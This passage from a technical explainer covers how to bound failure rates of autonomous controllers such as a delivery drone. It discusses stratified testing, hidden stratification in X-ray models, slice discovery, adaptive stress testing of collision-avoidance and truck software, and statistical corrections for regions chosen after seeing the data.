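She can get a better bound if she recorded the weather. With the failure counts from the earlier test of 10,000 landings and a third of β for each stratum, the upper bounds are about 0.20% for calm air, 1.4% for gusts and 70% for icing. All three bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so she can apply them to any depot without further tests. For the mountain depot, they give an upper bound of 7.3% on V, whose true value is 6.13%.

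*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes a similar reweighting for AI systems. It weights the test results for each class of conditions by that class's modelled share of real use instead of its share of the test. If the model underestimates how often ice occurs, the estimate will be too low. A bound for a set of mixtures allows for such errors, up to the limits the maker has chosen.

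Limiting the weights can also save many runs. Suppose icing never exceeds 3% of landings and the maker wants V to stay at or below 1% at every depot. She can accept a level of 10% for icing if the levels for calm air and gusts are each 0.7%. If no landing fails, she needs 39 icy landings and 583 in each of the other strata. Collecting them in natural weather takes about 6,500 landings, compared with about 40,800 for three separate certificates at 1%.

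The bound does not cover changes within a stratum, such as more freezing rain among the icy landings. To use named strata, the maker only has to recognize icing and collect enough landings in it, without reproducing an exact wind speed or temperature. To get the same protection for conditions she has not named, she has to bound the tail average of v(c), which again requires repeated runs in the same condition.

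## How are bad regions found that nobody has named?

A bad region is a set of operating conditions in which the controller fails much more often than average. Repeating failed runs can show that some conditions have a high failure rate, but not what those conditions have in common. To find out, engineers sort the failures they have already recorded or search a simulator for new ones.

### Combinations missing from the list

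Strata usually describe one circumstance at a time. A maker might certify a delivery robot on wet slopes and, separately, with heavy loads, and never notice that it falls when it carries a heavy load up a wet slope.

The drone's landing software could have a similar weakness. Suppose the drone carries a heavy parcel on one landing in twenty. In gusts, the software fails in 10% of landings with a heavy parcel and in none of the others. The failure rate in gusts is then 0.5%, so a 1% certificate for gusts would be true.

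The earlier count combined three circumstances and produced 60 strata. With more circumstances, testing every combination becomes impractical. Suppose the maker records wind speed, temperature, humidity, parcel weight, battery charge and the slope of the landing pad, and sorts each into four classes. That gives 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations. To certify a failure rate of at most 1% in every combination, with 95% confidence overall, she needs 1,126 clean landings in each, or about 4.6 million in total. Recording a seventh circumstance would more than quadruple the total.

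She can cover pairs of circumstances with far fewer landings. There are 15 pairs, each with 16 combinations of classes, for a total of 240, and every landing counts toward 15 of them. If she arranges the tests so that all 240 occur equally often, 13,504 clean landings are enough. Combinations of three circumstances need 64,640. These tests would catch the failures with heavy parcels in gusts, but each certificate averages over the remaining circumstances, so they could still miss a failure that requires four circumstances together.

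In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested every combination in a small set of operating conditions. Their controller spins a reversing car through 180 degrees, and it had succeeded in 90.11% of earlier tests on dry asphalt from a single starting state. They varied six settings in a simulator and ran each of the 1,152 combinations once. Only 195 runs (16.9%) met their acceptance test.

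The grid gives every combination the same weight, so this figure does not measure the success rate in use. Two of the six settings were the speed and angle at which the controller moves to its next phase, so part of the drop may come from changing the controller itself. Still, the experiment shows that a good result in one condition is weak evidence about the others. Chandra Shekar and colleagues explain that engineers can test the settings one at a time if each affects the outcome independently, but if the settings interact, only a joint sweep reveals where the controller fails.

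### Hidden groups in X-rays

Some of the clearest early evidence of unnamed bad regions comes from medicine. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied programs that make diagnoses from X-rays. A label such as "hip fracture" covers several kinds of case, and a program can do badly on one kind while the others keep its overall score high. The researchers call this hidden stratification and tried three ways of finding it.

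In schema completion, an expert lists the kinds of case beforehand and labels each test image by kind. A radiologist did this for 643 hip fractures. A detection program had found 98.1% of them overall but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, so it missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures in general. Like certifying named strata, this method fails if the expert leaves out an important group.

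In error auditing, an expert looks for a pattern in the program's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed errors in detecting pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labeled the test images by whether they showed a drain and calculated the program's score for each group, which is the chance that it ranks a random image with the condition above a random one without it.

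The score was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, so treated patients dominated the overall score. The patients in danger were those without drains, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

The third method groups images automatically. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means clustering to sort images into two to five groups, based on the numbers that the network computes for each image just before its decision. They then compared groups with high and low error rates. For pneumothorax, only 17% of the images in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group, so a person looking at the two groups would probably have noticed the difference. In a set of bone X-rays, the method spread two kinds of case almost evenly between the groups, although the researchers knew that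 the program's performance differed on them. Metal implants, for example, appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a later study of mammograms, found that programs were more likely to miss a finding if the breast tissue looked distorted, even after adjustment for tissue density, race and age. Such groups are hard to identify without adjustment because these attributes tend to occur together, so a poor result in one group may be due to its overlap with another.

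Clinical records may also lack the attribute that matters, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out. Clustering does not need such records, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a weakness in it. Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine took the image, so the network's internal numbers may contain little trace of the variation that causes the errors.

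### Sorting the failures in a log

If the drone's log records the circumstances of each landing, the maker can sort the failures with a decision tree. The algorithm tries every possible cut of every recorded quantity and keeps the one that best separates failures from successes. It then repeats this within each part. In a log of 10,000 landings, the first cut would probably isolate the icy landings, which account for 60 of the 74 failures. Later cuts might isolate the gusty landings with heavy parcels, a region with about 45 landings and five failures.

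The algorithm builds the tree one cut at a time, so it can miss combinations in which neither circumstance matters alone. If the drone failed only with light parcels in a headwind and heavy parcels in a tailwind, a cut on wind or weight alone might not look useful, and the algorithm could stop before finding either region.

Camera images and sensor traces have no obvious variable by which to divide them into regions. Researchers have developed slice discovery for such data. A slice discovery algorithm takes a trained model and labeled examples, and returns groups of similar examples on which the model does worse than average. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) uses a definition of this kind. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) adds that the average loss in the group should exceed the overall average by a chosen threshold. It also explains that the algorithm needs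 examples from outside the training data because a large network usually fits its training data almost perfectly.

Researchers test such algorithms by planting weaknesses and checking whether the algorithm finds them. *Domino* (2022) describes a way to generate datasets with groups on which a model underperforms. A common score, which *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes, matches each planted group with the most similar group that the algorithm found. It then counts how many of the ten most typical examples in the found group belong to the planted group. An algorithm can score ten out of ten and still miss most of the planted group, so *CB-SLICE* also measures how much of the whole matched group comes from the planted group.

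A group can also look bad because the algorithm has left out similar examples that the model handled well. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), citing work by Johnson and colleagues, warns that a model often does badly on the group an algorithm found but not on all the examples that fit the same description. For example, an algorithm might put failed heavy-parcel landings in a group but leave out most of the successful ones. Before testing such a group, the maker has to turn it into a rule that she can apply before the landing, such as "parcel over 2 kg and gusty wind".

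A good grouping can help even if nobody certifies it. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) used automatically discovered types of failure to build a monitor that warns when a crash is about to happen. On crash videos unlike those used to build it, the monitor scored 78% on a measure that combines missed crashes and false alarms, compared with 25% for a detector based on the video model VideoMAE. In indoor robot navigation, the corresponding scores were 50% and 22% in unfamiliar conditions, but a conventional detector did slightly better in familiar ones.

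Sorting runs by condition works better when failures depend on the condition than when they depend on chance within a run. Repeating runs under the same condition can measure the difference. *RoboVAST* (2026) reports navigation tests with 20 runs of each scenario. In one dataset, 94% of the failed runs came from scenarios in which all 20 runs failed, typically those with many obstacles or moving ones. In another dataset, with added sensor noise and dropouts, the figure was 33%, so the recorded scenario explains far fewer of the failures.

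### Searching a simulator for failures

A log contains only the conditions that occurred, so even a long one can miss a rare region. In a simulator, an engineer can search for failures by using the result of each run to choose the next one. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues on testing autonomous systems, covers both this search, called falsification, and the estimation of how probable failures are. The two tasks are separate because a search directed toward failures does not sample conditions at the rates at which they occur in use.

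Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system could fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A learning program chooses the disturbances in each simulated encounter, such as how the pilots turn and climb before the system gives an instruction. Each step adds the logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability to the program's reward. At the end, the reward increases by a bonus if the aircraft nearly collided, or decreases by the distance between them at their closest if they did not.

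The program uses the distance to track whether it is getting closer to a failure. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the encounters that end in a near collision, the most probable one has the highest score.

The program builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences. It follows branches that have scored well, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried, then adds a new branch and finishes the encounter with random disturbances. It uses the final score to update the value of every branch on that path.

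In 100 encounters between two aircraft, the search found a near collision in 18. When Lee and colleagues gave random sampling the same computing time, it found none. With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some of these happened because the aircraft coordinate in pairs, so all three could receive conflicting messages and none would climb or descend out of the way. The developers already knew of this flaw, but the search found it without their help, and a list of weather classes would not include this kind of region.

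More recently, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied such searches to a commercial autonomous truck's driving software in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested the software while another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs with random errors. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 further runs.

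Those crashes were similar because the search kept repeating one pattern of errors, which Warner and colleagues call mode collapse. They also tried a diffusion model, which learns to generate many different error sequences that lead to crashes. It caused crashes in only 3.1% of 300 runs, but the crashes were more varied and required errors that were more likely to occur. The choice of search therefore affects both the number and the variety of failures an engineer finds.

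*Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) compared random tests, a regular grid and a genetic algorithm for finding failures in a surgical robot that withdraws an instrument from an eye. A test fails if, for example, the instrument's tip leaves the permitted opening. The genetic algorithm creates new tests by altering and combining those that failed or came closest to failing. Across all their experiments, the researchers observed seven patterns of failure.

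| Search | Tests | Grid cells visited | Tests that failed | Patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18,412 | 52% | 3.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Grid | 5,075 | 100% | 9.0% | 3 of 7 |
| Genetic algorithm | 18,412 | 12% | 89% | 7 of 7 |

The grid visited every cell but missed four of the seven known patterns, because inputs within one cell can lead to different failures. The genetic algorithm found all seven but visited only an eighth of the cells. (This share, like the one for the random tests, is an average over four runs.) There may be other patterns that none of the searches reached.

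The same researchers tested an older version of the software with a known defect that appears only when two motors are near their limits. In random tests, the defective version failed in 3.33% of runs and the repaired version in 3.39%, so the overall rate did not reveal the defect. Among runs with two motors near their limits, the rates were 6.1% and 4.2%, but with only about 750 such runs for each version, chance could easily explain the difference. The genetic algorithm ran about 14 times as many tests under that condition, and the defective version again failed slightly more often. This evidence is stronger, but weaker than the same number of independent tests would provide, because the algorithm derives its tests from one another.

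A search can also start at the extremes. For the reversing car, Chandra Shekar and colleagues' search first tries every combination of the lowest and highest settings in each kind of weather, which takes 128 runs instead of 1,152. Where one run passes and another along the same line fails, it keeps testing halfway between them until it finds the boundary. It then probes the middle of the range and tests around every combination that passed. This saves runs if failures mostly occur at the extremes, but it could miss a small pocket of failures in between.

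### Judging a region after choosing it

Like the worst conditions in a sample, the worst region in a log may look bad only by chance. If the system that fails equally often everywhere made 10,000 landings, and the maker divided them into 100 regions of 100 each, the system would typically seem to fail in 3% or 4% of landings in the worst region.

Choosing a region because it looks good is more dangerous. Suppose she wants to find conditions in which the drone may fly, and examines 1,000 candidate regions with 299 landings in each. If the true failure rate is 1.1% in every region, about 37 regions will have no failures in their 299 landings. Using the zero-failure rule, she would certify that each of these has a failure rate of at most 1%, and every certificate would be false.

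One remedy is to test the chosen region again with fresh runs. 299 new landings without a failure are enough for a 1% certificate, however many regions she examined, because those landings did not influence her choice. If the region fails and she moves on to another, she has to divide β between the two tests.

Fresh runs can also confirm that a region is bad. If ten of 100 new landings with heavy parcels in gusts failed, she could be 95% confident that the failure rate there was at least about 5.5%. She could instead search one half of her log for bad regions and test them on the other half. But with about 45 such landings in 10,000, the second half would contain only about 22.

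The other remedy is a bound that holds for all candidate regions together. She lists the candidates before seeing the data and divides β among them, as she would for named strata. With 1,000 candidates, each gets 0.005%, so the zero-failure rule requires

n ≥ ln(0.05/1,000) / ln(1 − 0.01) = 985.4

or 986 clean landings in a region instead of 299. The regions may overlap, and she may choose as many of them as she likes afterward. This remedy suits a maker who has a large log and cannot easily produce more runs in a particular region.

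Doubling the number of candidate regions adds only about 69 to the number of landings needed. If six circumstances are each divided into four ordered classes, each circumstance has ten possible ranges of adjoining classes, and a million regions combine one range from each. A decision tree can return only regions of this kind. Whichever one it returns, 1,673 clean landings there are enough, but a rare region seldom has that many. If the boundaries can lie anywhere, the list of candidates is infinite, and the number of landings needed depends on how complicated the regions may be, much as Barber and colleagues found for prediction ranges.

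The same correction applies to evidence that a region is bad. In the log, all five failures in gusts might occur among the 45 landings with heavy parcels. If weight made no difference, the chance of this would be about one in four million. But if the maker had searched a million regions, the chance of finding at least one pattern this unlikely could be as high as 25%. The pattern would be a good reason to test heavy parcels in gusts, but it wouldn't prove that they are dangerous.

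### When a search finds nothing

A search can prove that a bad region exists. If the maker's search turns up heavy parcels in gusts, and fresh runs confirm a high failure rate there, the finding is valid regardless of how she found the region.

She still has to check that the failures are realistic and that the controller could have avoided them. *WM-Cov* (2026), which proposes ways to judge tests of driving software, recommends counting invalid scenarios and repeated failures separately, because many failures may be of one narrow type. In the truck experiment, braking could not physically have prevented four of the nine crashes that the diffusion model caused, and Warner and colleagues attributed only the other five to the driving software.

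Finding nothing is much weaker evidence than finding a failure. Lee and colleagues explain that when their search ended without a near collision, either none was possible from that starting position or the search had missed it. They found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters, but nobody knows how many of the other 82 could also have ended in one. The search's power, meaning its chance of finding a failure that exists, could therefore be anywhere between 18% and 100%.

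This uncertainty makes a large difference. Suppose the maker thinks there is a 30% chance that her software has a bad region. If a search with a power of 18% finds nothing, she should lower that estimate only to 26%. If the search had a power of 90%, she could lower it to 4%.

Researchers can measure how well a search finds failures by testing it on trials whose outcomes they already know. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) compared searches this way on 824 trials, weighting failures by their impact. After 50 trials, the best search had found 86% of the weighted failures that a perfect search could have found in 50 trials, while spreading the trials evenly had found 25%.

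The drone's maker could plant weaknesses in copies of her software and see how many the search finds. If it found all of 29 randomly chosen weaknesses, she could be 95% confident that it finds at least 90% of weaknesses like the ones she planted. A real weakness that nobody has imagined may be harder to find.

Random testing is less likely than a guided search to find rare failures, but it can bound how often failures occur. The truck's 2,000 random runs without a crash show with 95% confidence that crashes occur in less than 0.15% of runs under the assumed errors and in that one maneuver. A guided search of 2,000 runs without a crash would give no such bound, because nobody would know how likely the search was to miss one.
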